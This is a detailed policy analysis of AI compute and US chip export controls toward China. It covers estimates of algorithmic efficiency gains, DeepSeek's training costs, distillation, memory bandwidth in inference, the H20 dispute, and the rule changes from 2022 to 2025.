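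The weak point in the estimate is k, which describes how much ability rises with compute. To measure it, Ho, Denain and colleagues needed models of different sizes built with the same recipe, and they had only 12, from three generations of Meta's Llama. A small change in k greatly changes the estimated yearly gain, because if extra compute adds little ability, better methods must explain more of the progress. The estimate was fourfold using the Llama 2 models and twentyfold using the Llama 3.1 models. The full range was from 1-fold, meaning no gain, to 50-fold.

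Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of danger from advanced AI, estimated how quickly the training compute needed to repeat an ability falls once someone has shown it. For *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, he grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on an index of ten tests. At each level of ability, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and 57-fold a year in an average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted most.

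Scher's trend lines often pass through only a few points, and one of them fell 30,000-fold a year. That line began with Grok 3, which xAI trained with a great deal of compute. About a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less, but training methods had not improved that much in a week. Scher found that the median barely changed when he left out such models. Newer models also reason at length before they answer, so using them takes more compute, which offsets some of the saving in training. Their developers may also have prepared them for the particular tests. Scher's overall estimate was a 20-fold fall a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. A critic who called his method unreliable still forecast a fall of about 13-fold over the following year.

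Two Alibaba models make the faster rate more plausible. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. That is equivalent to about a 40-fold reduction per year. But the smaller model produced many more tokens per answer and cost more to run.

The lower estimates measure how much further a leading developer's compute goes each year. Scher's estimate is for followers, who know that the goal is reachable and can learn from the leader's models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found a similar contrast within one set of models. Methods that all developers shared made compute only 7.5 times as efficient over the whole period, while the compute needed for some modest abilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three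 well-known figures describe different kinds of progress, one of them in inference, even though all three are about threefold to fourfold a year. Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

### Gains that need scale

All three estimates assume that a better method reduces the compute needed by a fixed proportion. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the reduction depends on how much compute a developer has. They first removed improvements one at a time from a small transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. Most of the improvements each saved less than half the compute. Together, they made training 7.9 times as efficient as it was with an older design, the LSTM, which reads text in sequence. Multiplying the separate savings would have predicted a 21.7-fold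 gain.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one that took more compute. They extended the two curves to the training budgets of 2023 and got a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. The move to transformers and the Chinchilla rule for balancing parameters and training text accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. At a budget of about 10¹⁶ operations, a millionth of the 2023 level, the total gain was only about 20-fold.

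This result strengthens the case for controls. If much of the measured progress came from applying a few old ideas at larger scale, a country whose compute stops growing will gain less efficiency each year than the averages suggest. Its researchers will also find it harder to recognize ideas that help only in large runs. But the conclusion depends on extending curves by about five powers of ten from experiments whose largest models had 29 million parameters. And a Chinese developer that trains with a tenth of an American rival's compute still works at a scale where transformers do very well.

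Better data may matter as much as better model designs. Epoch AI points out that a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although the two designs are not very different. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) used small-scale tests to compare 2019 model designs with later ones, and a 2019 collection of web pages with a 2025 collection that programs had filtered for usefulness. The newer data helped more than the newer designs, though Patel and Han caution against concluding that work on designs hardly mattered. Chip export controls do not stop anyone from filtering text, but they do limit developers who want to generate large amounts of artificial text, because running the model that writes it takes chips.

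### What happens to a 10,000-chip training run

Suppose a model takes 10,000 chips to train today. A developer who wants to match its ability later, with the same type of chip and the same training time, will need the following numbers of chips.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Chips after one year | Chips after two years | Time until 1,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3,300 | 1,100 | 25 months |
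| 6-fold | 1,700 | 280 | 15 months |
| 16-fold | 630 | 40 | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 170 | 3 | 7 months |

The last row should not be taken literally. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues warned that they had no compelling evidence that anyone could train extremely small models to match much larger ones, and Gundlach and colleagues' results give reason to doubt it. But even at the threefold rate, a buyer who would struggle to smuggle 10,000 chips now might manage the 1,100 needed for the same ability in two years.

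Meanwhile, training compute for the models that use the most is growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which says the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations. At that rate, a leader training on 10,000 chips today would use the equivalent of 250,000 in two years. If efficiency also tripled each year, the leader would have 225 times its original effective compute, while a follower that started level and still had 10,000 chips would have nine times. The follower could then build the original model with a ninth of its chips (the access effect), but the leader would have applied the same efficiency gains to a larger run (the performance effect) and would be 25-fold ahead.

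Fivefold growth in compute times a threefold gain in efficiency gives a g of 15, the higher of the two values in the lag table. If the efficiency gain were sixfold, g would be 30, and a rival with a tenth of the compute would trail by about eight months instead of ten. Scher's 16-fold rate does not belong in this calculation because it includes gains that followers take from leaders.

Training compute has not grown steadily from one model to the next. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model. Post-training teaches a finished text predictor to reason and follow instructions. GPT-5 was still ahead by 0.56 units on the scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, about as much as the best models usually gain in a year. So a leading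 developer can sometimes make a year's progress without a larger training run. The case is weaker evidence about OpenAI's total need for chips, because developers spend most of their compute on experiments, and post-training experiments use chips too.

### DeepSeek-V3 and what its cost left out

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published V3, a model that seemed to show the leap in efficiency. According to its technical report, DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about 2.8 million chip-hours, which is 57 days if all the chips ran throughout. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that came to about $5.6 million.

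V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations under the 6ND rule. DeepSeek further reduced the chips it needed by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and by compressing the data the model stores about earlier text.

The $5.6 million covers the final training run, including the short post-training stage. The technical report states that the figure excludes DeepSeek's earlier research and trial runs. It is a rental figure, so it also excludes salaries and the price of buying the chips. The earlier research and trial runs probably used more compute than the final run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, used much more compute on experiments than on their final runs. V3's reported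 cost is therefore not enough to work out how many chips a company needs to develop such a model.

Critics took V3 as proof that the controls had failed, since a Chinese company had come close to the best American models with about 2,000 weakened chips. Supporters replied that the chip, Nvidia's H800, was legal to sell to China until BIS tightened the rules in October 2023. To satisfy the first rule, Nvidia had given the H800 slower links between chips than the H100, but almost the same processing speed for AI. DeepSeek's engineers got around the slow links by having the chips calculate and exchange data at the same time.

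The supporters are right that the later limits would have made the same run much harder to assemble. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), 2,048 H800s equal about 13,700 H20s, the chip Nvidia designed after the loophole closed. But if the number of chips needed falls sixfold each year, a run that took 2,048 chips in late 2024 would take about 60 two years later, and closing the loophole does not change that.

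DeepSeek also built a reasoning model, R1, on top of V3 and released it within months of OpenAI's o1, the first model of this kind. Epoch AI estimates R1's training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ operations and offers a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. At a g of 15, a tenfold shortage of compute would mean a ten-month lag, but R1 arrived sooner than that. DeepSeek had its own inventions, including a way to train a model by trial and error with less compute, but it also knew from o1 that reasoning models worked.

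DeepSeek kept improving its models with almost the same amount of training compute. In September 2025 it released V3.2-Exp, which Epoch estimates took 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. In Scher's data, no earlier model with a known amount of training compute had performed as well. The largest American runs were by then on course to exceed 10²⁶ operations, at least 26 times as much. By the spring of 2026, the dispute over DeepSeek had shifted from its chips to its training data, after Anthropic accused it of training on Claude's outputs.

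### How far distillation can carry a follower

A developer short of compute can invent better methods, copy the leader's methods or learn from the leader's models. Epoch AI asks whether each route helps the follower more than the leader, because a method that helps both equally doesn't narrow the gap. It sees no such advantage for the follower in invention, because companies with plenty of compute can run more experiments and hire more of the best researchers. Such companies produced the transformer and the first reasoning models.

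Developers can copy a leader's methods, but doing so takes time. A small academic team nearly matched Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with little public information. A follower still has to find out which details matter and then run its own training while the leader moves on. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with small budgets catch up, acknowledges that they might do so far more slowly if leading companies kept their efficiency gains secret.

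Distillation lets a follower learn from the leader's model, and the leader gets no such help in return. In the strict sense, the follower trains its model to match the probabilities that a stronger model assigns to each possible next token. Companies rarely reveal those probabilities to outsiders, so rivals use a looser version in which they send the stronger model many questions and train on its answers. The answers contain worked solutions that the follower would otherwise have to pay people to write or have its own model find by trial and error. Estimates of training compute usually count only the follower's run and not the compute that went into the stronger model, which is one reason Scher's catch-up rates are so high.

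Anthropic's accusation named Moonshot and MiniMax as well as DeepSeek. Anthropic alleged that MiniMax had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. At 10,000 tokens each, the length suggested by the researcher Nathan Lambert, that would be 100 billion tokens. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to distill R1 into smaller models, so the alleged quantity would have been more than enough. But a competitor's accusation does not establish how much Claude's answers improved the accused companies' models, and distinctive phrases shared by two companies' models are weak evidence of copying.

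R1's smaller versions give a better idea of what distillation can do. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. On an easier mathematics test, the smallest model scored 83.9%, compared with 97.3% for R1. Distillation thus preserves narrow skills much better than broad knowledge, and a distilled model can look stronger on a few popular tests than it is in general use.

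Epoch guesses that, across a wide range of abilities, distillation reduces the compute a follower needs by several times, but less than tenfold. With a threefold reduction, a tenfold shortage shrinks to 3.3-fold, and the lag at a g of 15 falls from ten months to about five. The follower must still do large-scale training by trial and error to get dependable reasoning. A leading company could limit distillation by reserving its best model for itself or for selected customers. That would be more effective than any rule about chips, since a follower needs only an account to query a model in an American data center.

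### Training one model at several sites

A developer may want to train one model across several sites because it bought its chips in small lots or because no single site has enough electricity. In ordinary training, each chip works on a different piece of text, and after every step the chips combine their corrections to the model's parameters. They do this over very fast links within a building, but connections between cities are slower, so chips have to wait for one another. Engineers can let each site work alone for many steps before combining results, but the sites' copies of the model then grow different, which makes training less effective.

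There is little public evidence on the size of this loss in a frontier training run. If a developer lost a quarter of its compute this way, its shortage would grow by a third, which would add a little over a month to its lag when g is 15. Scattered chips would still be usable for training with a loss of that size, which would weaken any control that relied on spotting a single very large data center.

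## Measurements of use: what reasoning models and agents demand of chips

Until 2024, developers improved language models mainly by scaling up pre-training. They have since found that a trained model can do harder tasks if it computes for longer, so a country short of chips may be unable to get the best results even from a model it already has. Running models this way also depends on a property of chips that total processing performance (TPP) does not measure.

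### Longer answers, trial answers and agents

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and every step takes compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes sequential scaling, where the model follows one line of reasoning for longer, from parallel scaling, where it makes many separate attempts and a program picks the best or most common answer. Accuracy tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, so if a tenfold increase in compute adds five percentage points, the next five points require another tenfold increase.

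Developers also use this kind of computation in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Producing those attempts is inference, even though it happens before the model is released. Agents add a third demand, since they search the web, run code, read the results and choose the next step, sometimes for hours. An agent that does AI research needs chips for its own reasoning and more chips for the experiments it designs.

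Using a model can take more compute than training it. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, while generating a token takes about two. Use therefore takes more total compute than pre-training once the model has generated more than three times as many tokens as it was trained on. With 10 trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer, that happens after 30 billion answers, or after 300 million if reasoning makes each answer 100 times longer. Inference already accounted for 60% of Google's energy use for machine learning between 2019 and 2021, before reasoning models, according to figures that Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite.

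### What happens to rules based on training compute

Some AI laws single out models by the compute used to train them. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models above 10²⁶. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, explained how inference undermines such thresholds. He cited research suggesting that ten times the inference compute often helps as much as three to ten times the pre-training compute, and offered a rule of thumb:

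effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

A model trained with 10²⁴ operations and then given 10,000 times the usual inference compute, or four orders of magnitude more, would score 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. It would perform like a model trained with almost 10²⁷ operations but fall below both thresholds.

Ord also explained why this exchange has limits. Many methods of using more inference reach a plateau, beyond which extra compute adds nothing, and raising the plateau takes research. With a model at the level of GPT-4, most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference compute might be wasted. But the plateaus were rising quickly. OpenAI had shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. Extra inference also helps some tasks much more than others, especially mathematics and programming,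 where a program can check the answer, and work that takes people a long time.

When Ord wrote, news reports suggested that pre-training had stalled. The largest training runs have since grown, so inference has added to total chip demand instead of replacing the demand from training.

Export controls classify chips rather than models, so they don't fail in the way a training threshold does. Ord's analysis strengthens the case for them in one respect, because stolen or openly published parameters are worth less to someone who can't run the model at length. But inference is easier than training to spread over several sites, which makes it harder for a government to find. Users can also use 1,000 times the normal amount of compute on one important problem and the normal amount on everything else. A shortage of chips would then limit the number of hard problems a country can work on, but not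 necessarily their difficulty.

If developers use the extra inference during training, the effect on progress could be larger. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. It used search to find better moves than its network would have chosen alone, trained the network to predict those moves, and repeated the process. After 40 days, the network alone played at about the level of a human professional, and with search it played far better than any human. Ord was unsure whether the method would work for language models. If it does, a shortage of inference chips would also slow the development of better models.

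Governments could try to regulate the use of models directly. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated 20 ways to do so, such as metering tokens, filtering outputs and limiting how many requests a customer can make. Commercial providers already run the basic technology for 15 of them. Against a state that runs the models itself, Ansari rated 17 as inadequate and three as offering partial protection: secure hardware that certifies what it is running, signed records of an agent's actions, and rate limits. The ratings are one researcher's judgments, and a second rater who checked seven of them agreed on five. The finding that none is adequate is less sensitive to such disagreements, because a government with its own chips and an open-weight model doesn't need a commercial provider. Ansari concluded that controls on hardware, including export controls, would have to cover that case.

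### Why memory speed sets the pace

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory and do a small amount of arithmetic with each one. The arithmetic units often finish before the next numbers arrive and have to wait.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, for a total of 70 gigabytes. Nvidia's H20 can read 4.0 terabytes a second from memory and its H100 can read 3.35, according to *Efficient Heterogeneous Large Language Model Decoding with Model-Attention Disaggregation* (2024). If the chip writes a single answer, its highest possible speed is:

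H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 = 57 tokens a second

H100: 3,350 ÷ 70 = 48 tokens a second

The H20 is 19% faster here, although the H100 calculates nearly seven times as fast. Each token takes about 140 billion operations. With 8-bit numbers, the H100 could do the arithmetic for about 14,000 tokens a second, but it uses about 0.3% of that capacity.

*SPAD* (2025) found the same pattern with a simulated H100 that only generated text. Removing nearly 20% of its processing cores slowed it by about 2%.

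TPP therefore greatly understates what an H20 can do in this kind of work. The November 2026 threshold for foreign data centers is about 750 H100s, or about 5,060 H20s. If every chip generated one answer at a time, the H20s would produce about eight times as much text as the H100s.

### When the H100 is faster

Companies usually group requests into batches, so that the chip reads each parameter once and uses it for every answer in the batch. Adding an answer doesn't increase the time spent reading parameters, but it does add arithmetic, and in a large enough batch the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. For the 70-gigabyte model, this happens above about 37 answers on the H20 and about 295 on the H100.

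| Answers written at once | H20, total tokens a second | H100, total tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 48 |
| 10 | 570 | 480 |
| 44 | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| 100 | 2,100 | 4,800 |
| 300 | 2,100 | 14,100 |

These upper limits ignore the memory each answer needs for its cache, where the model stores intermediate results about earlier text and rereads them for every new token. The cache grows with the length of the text, and Somala points out in *Ban the H20* that in long tasks it can outgrow the model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and an H20 has 96, so a 70-gigabyte model leaves 10 gigabytes for caches on the H100 and 26 on the H20. Companies can spread a model over several chips to make room, but long reasoning and agent tasks still keep batches small, which favors the H20. DeepSeek's method of compressing the cache, which Somala says shrinks it by over 90%, allows larger batches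 and so shifts the advantage in short and medium-length work back towards the H100.

The ranking also reverses when the model reads a prompt. All the words of a prompt are available at the start, so the chip can process them together. *HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026) estimates that arithmetic becomes the limit at about 1,000 tokens. At full speed, an H100 would process a 10,000-token prompt for the 70-gigabyte model in 0.7 seconds, and an H20 would take 4.7 seconds. Agents read a lot of code, documents and search results, so this delay can matter as much as writing speed.

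Engineers can avoid the choice by using different chips for the two jobs. "HBM Is Not All You Need" proposes reading prompts on chips with fast arithmetic and cheaper memory, then generating answers on chips with high-bandwidth memory. This could help Chinese companies. The gaming and workstation cards they have been buying from Nvidia are mostly useful for simpler work such as processing prompts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. A buyer who pairs those cards with H20s gets a better system than the rating of either chip suggests.

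### The dispute over the H20

The US government blocked sales of the H20 to China in 2025 and later allowed them again. *The H20 Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued for a ban. It argued that the rules dated from a time when inference mattered little to frontier development, but that Chinese developers could now use H20s to generate synthetic training text and run reinforcement learning. Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion, and Nvidia could instead use that manufacturing capacity to make chips for American buyers. The think tank proposed adding memory speed to the export thresholds, or restricting any data center chip packaged with memory that already needs a license when sold separately.

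Limiting memory speed would be the more durable of these proposals. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) describes some newer Groq chips that keep their working data in fast memory inside the processor. These chips can generate text quickly without any high-bandwidth memory, so a rule about packaged memory would not cover them.

The Institute for Progress said the H20 was 20% faster than the H100 at inference. Somala says only that the H20 has this advantage when batches are small. The difference matters for reinforcement learning, where no user is waiting and a developer can generate hundreds of attempts in one batch. The H100 is much better at this when the attempts are short, but when they run to tens of thousands of tokens, their caches fill the memory and the H20 becomes more competitive.

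Somala also argues for acting early because inference chips stay useful for longer. He estimates that a chip one generation old might deliver 60% to 70% of a current chip's inference performance, so H20s sold now would serve China for years. But if older Nvidia chips and Chinese chips already do inference well, denying China H20s removes a smaller part of its capacity, which weakens his case.

In *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, Leicht gives the best reply he can, without fully endorsing it. He writes that a buyer with only H20s could not build a competitive frontier model, so the chip is for deployment, not development. American controls had targeted frontier development, while China planned to use AI throughout its economy. A ban on inference chips would suggest to Beijing that Washington now wanted to hold back Chinese growth in general, and Beijing might respond with sabotage,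 limits on raw material exports or faster plans against Taiwan. H20 sales would also keep Chinese companies from building their software around Huawei's chips for a few more years.

The distinction between deployment and development is weak because a company can move its chips from one to the other. Leicht acknowledges that H20s could free better chips for training. Replacing 10,000 H100s that serve users would take about 8,400 H20s with small batches and up to 67,000 with very large ones. Even at the less favorable rate, 1.3 million H20s could replace about 194,000 H100s. The gain for training would depend on how many H100s Chinese companies were using for inference.

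The rest of Leicht's argument depends more on predictions about Beijing. He doesn't say how likely retaliation is, and he himself raises the objection that every H20 that meets demand inside China frees a Huawei chip for export, which would compete with American chips abroad.

The US decision in 2026 to license the H200 makes the H20 less important to this dispute. The H200 has both fast arithmetic and fast memory, which the Institute for Progress says makes it better at inference than the H100.

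### Shortages and idle data centers

Chinese companies have had trouble meeting demand for their models. In July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions for its Kimi K3 model because it lacked compute (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). In November, DeepSeek's users complained of new daily limits on free use, which some reached in less than two hours (Yicai Global, 2026, *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power*). Moonshot also discussed renting at least 8,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Europe, and Tom's Hardware reports that it wanted them to serve users.

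National figures suggest that these are not isolated cases. A Chinese state-backed institute found that demand for AI compute in the first quarter of 2026 was 417% higher than a year earlier, while supply was 128% higher, according to Assodigitale's *Cina, la domanda di capacità AI cresce del 417%* (2026). If supply had matched demand a year earlier, it would have met about 44% of demand in that quarter. *China's AI data center token costs hinge on access to advanced GPUs* (Huang, 2026) reports an analysis in which restricted access to high-end chips was the most critical cost burden in producing tokens in China.

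Huawei raised the price of its upcoming Ascend 950DT by 20% to 50% within two months because high-bandwidth memory was scarce, according to TechCentral.ie's *Prices of Chinese AI chips soar due to shortage of HBM memory*. The shortage is worldwide, but American controls also force Chinese buyers into more expensive unofficial channels. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that the memory speed of Chinese chips had grown by about 24% a year, compared with 13% for other chips, but warned that the memory controls could make it harder for Chinese chips to catch up.

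The claim that shortages restrict deployment more than training is harder to establish. Customers notice daily usage limits immediately, but outsiders rarely hear about canceled experiments. A company can also limit use to save compute for training, so usage limits may reflect a shortage in both. American developers are short of compute too, and some of China's shortage comes from rapid growth in demand that would have strained supply even without export controls.

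Some people in the Chinese industry see the opposite pattern. In the Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, Zhang Yi, who runs a research firm, said he expected acute short-term pressure on model training and data center construction. Jia Zijian, who founded an education company, said that firms building applications had felt little effect because few of them train their own models. His account is consistent with model developers absorbing most of the shortage, but application firms would feel it if those developers raised prices or cut off customers.

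Reports of idle data centers are compatible with a shortage of advanced computing capacity. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) reports that companies cannot get enough advanced capacity, while some weaker capacity goes unused because of incompatible software, poor scheduling and a mismatch between supply and demand. Somala cites an Alibaba researcher who said that many supposed clusters of 10,000 GPUs were collections of disconnected chips in different places. These scattered chips are poorly suited to training a large model but could run smaller models for many users. A count of China's chips therefore overstates what its companies can use today, and better software could bring some of the idle capacity into use without new imports.

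### How many chips military uses need

Armed forces need very different amounts of compute for different tasks. The small models on board many weapons hardly depend on data center chips. Planning, intelligence analysis and cyberattacks could depend on large models and agents, but even these tasks may need only a small share of a country's chips.

Suppose an army wants to run 10,000 agents around the clock on the 70-gigabyte model. If each H20 runs ten agents, which leaves room for long tasks, the army needs 1,000 chips. A model ten times as large would need about 10,000 chips, less than 1% of the 1.3 million H20s that Chinese companies had ordered. Real systems run slower than these theoretical speeds, but even if the larger model needed five times as many chips, the total would be only 50,000. The army could also reduce demand by saving its longest reasoning for its few most important problems.

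Jimmy Goodrich, a specialist in export controls, thinks the danger comes from larger numbers of chips. According to TBPN Digest's *H20 is the world's best inference chip by cost per token* (2025), he warned that agents running on H20s could support Chinese cyberwarfare and drone networks at scale. The number of chips would matter most if attackers and defenders both used agents, because the side with more chips could search more software for flaws. An army that wanted to train its own frontier model would also need far more chips than one that ran a published model.

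Military purchasing records can show which chips an army buys directly, but not how much computing capacity it rents or borrows from civilian companies. A chip shortage across the Chinese economy would do little to limit military uses that need only a few thousand chips, unless the government gave civilian companies priority over the army, which it has no obvious reason to do.

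## The policy record, October 2022 to November 2025

Between October 2022 and November 2025, the US government repeatedly rewrote or reversed its rules on AI chips. It made some changes because chip designers or AI developers had made a threshold outdated, and others because a new administration, a trade negotiation or a lobbying campaign had changed its priorities. Better drafting can fix an outdated threshold, but it can't stop a government from dropping a rule it no longer wants.

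### October 2022: processing speed and links between chips

BIS first restricted Nvidia's AI chips in August 2022, when it told the company by letter that sales of the A100 and the newer H100 to China would need a license. BIS can send such a letter without publishing a rule, but the letter binds only the company that receives it. In October, BIS published limits that applied to every chipmaker.

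The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design weapons, plan military operations and monitor its citizens. Older controls often depended on an exporter knowing that a product would have a military use. BIS argued that these controls had become less effective because China was removing the barriers between its civilian and defense industries. It therefore applied the new limits to the whole country.

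A chip needed a license if it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips and scored at least 4,800 on the measure that BIS later renamed total processing performance (TPP). Training a large model takes both fast arithmetic and fast links. BIS took each chip's figures from the manufacturer's manual or brochure.

Since a chip had to meet both conditions, a manufacturer could avoid the rule by lowering either figure. The A100 scored about 4,990, so Nvidia could have slowed it by 4% to bring it under the processing limit. The H100 scored about 15,800 and would have had to lose 70% of its speed. Slowing the links was enough to exempt either chip. Within weeks Nvidia was offering the A800, an A100 with slower links, and in 2023 it added the H800, an H100 with slower links.

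The slower links made large training runs harder, but DeepSeek's engineers later worked around this limit when they trained V3 on H800s. BIS had refused to give companies six months' notice of the rule, partly because Chinese buyers could have used the time to acquire chipmaking tools and stockpile supercomputer parts. The gap in the rule then let Chinese buyers spend about a year acquiring chips that were nearly as good for training as the banned ones.

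### October 2023: the H20

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that some chips outside its limits "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". It dropped the link-speed test, citing public comments, recent technology and its own analysis (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). A TPP of 4,800 was now enough on its own to require a license, and new performance density limits covered many weaker chips. The rule was to take effect in mid-November, but in late October the government told Nvidia to apply it immediately to its main data center chips.

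BIS also extended the license requirement to countries in the Middle East and Central Asia after finding that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centers outside China. Buyers in most of the added countries could expect approval unless they had a parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country.

Chips for gaming and other uses outside data centers stayed exempt below a TPP of 4,800, because BIS didn't want its density limits to cover more of them as they improved. Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 4090, was already above that threshold, and Nvidia soon offered China a slightly slower version, the RTX 4090 D, that was below it.

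For data centers, Nvidia designed the H20. The differences between its Chinese products follow the differences between the two rules.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Memory speed (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,990 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800, for the 2022 rule | 4,990 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800, for the 2022 rule | 15,800 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20, for the 2023 rule | 2,370 | 900 | 4.0 |

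In 2022 Nvidia cut the link speed and kept the processing speed. In 2023 it cut the processing speed, restored the links and added faster memory, because BIS no longer limited links and had never limited memory. The H20 uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100, about 814 square millimeters, which lowers its performance density to 2.9, below the limit of 3.2.

The 2023 rule restricted training much more than its predecessor because it forced a deep cut in processing speed. But BIS set those limits before reasoning models made fast memory more valuable.

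### December 2024: memory

In December 2024, BIS began requiring a license for high-bandwidth memory that moves more than two gigabytes a second per square millimeter. The main target was China's own chip industry. Huawei can design AI processors, but those processors need this memory, and three companies outside China, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, made nearly all of the world's supply.

Under the rule, Huawei could no longer buy the memory on its own. But the rule did not count memory separately once it was packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could still sell China the H20, which carried 96 gigabytes of it. That combination is better suited to holding back Chinese chipmakers than to limiting how much AI China can run.

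Chinese companies, reportedly including Huawei and Baidu, had stockpiled Samsung's memory in the months before the rule. During trade talks in the summer of 2025, Chinese officials reportedly asked Washington to ease the restriction. The request suggests the shortage was hurting China, although negotiators also ask for concessions they don't need. The rule was still in force at the end of November 2025.

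### January 2025: a rule for the whole world

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended chip controls to most of the world and placed the first export controls on the parameters, or weights, of advanced AI models. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the policy rested on the idea that scale in computing power, data and consumer use would probably unlock major breakthroughs within a decade. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) said only that performance "may continue" to improve as developers increased the scale and efficiency of their models. If scale does bring breakthroughs, the location of the largest data centers matters even if no chips reach China.

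*The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025) describes three tiers of countries. Eighteen close allies, including Japan and the United Kingdom, could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes faced a presumption that export licences would be denied. The middle tier covered all other countries, grouping India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland with Yemen.

BIS gave each country in the middle tier a quota of 790 million TPP, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. That equals about 50,000 H100s, and it had to last until the end of 2027. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) listed several ways around the quota:

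- Orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips needed no license and did not count.
- A government that aligned its export controls and technology security with Washington's could double its quota.
- A company that met strict security standards could buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 chips over two years.

American cloud companies could also get a general authorization to build abroad, but they had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. Harithas counts 19 requirements for this authorization, including staff vetting, reports on where chips were installed and limits on how fast anyone could copy data from systems holding model weights.

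CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes the rule as working in tandem with a second one to close off China's access to advanced computing. The second rule required chip factories to presume that an advanced processor was restricted unless a trusted company had designed or packaged it, or its transistor count was low enough. The Bureau of Industry and Security published it on January 16 and had to correct its list of controlled chips by February 14, according to the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

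### How the quotas would have aged

A quota fixed in TPP allows fewer chips as chips improve. Harithas calculates that 50,000 H100s are equivalent in TPP to about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s, 13,200 of its GB300s, or 6,400 of the chips he expected by 2027. The quota's total computing power stays the same, but if the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, it would have shrunk to a twenty-fifth of its original size relative to those runs within two years.

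Harithas says the aim was to keep middle-tier countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which the rule placed at 10²⁶ training operations. But a country that put its whole quota of 50,000 H100s into one data center could have trained a model at that threshold in about 58 days. This assumes the chips ran at 40% of their rated speed, a plausible rate for a large run, and so performed about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. The quota would have kept countries behind only because the leaders were moving past the threshold and because most countries would have divided their chips among many users.

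Better methods would also have weakened the quota. If efficiency triples each year, a country could have matched the 2025 frontier in 2027 with a ninth of the compute needed in 2025.

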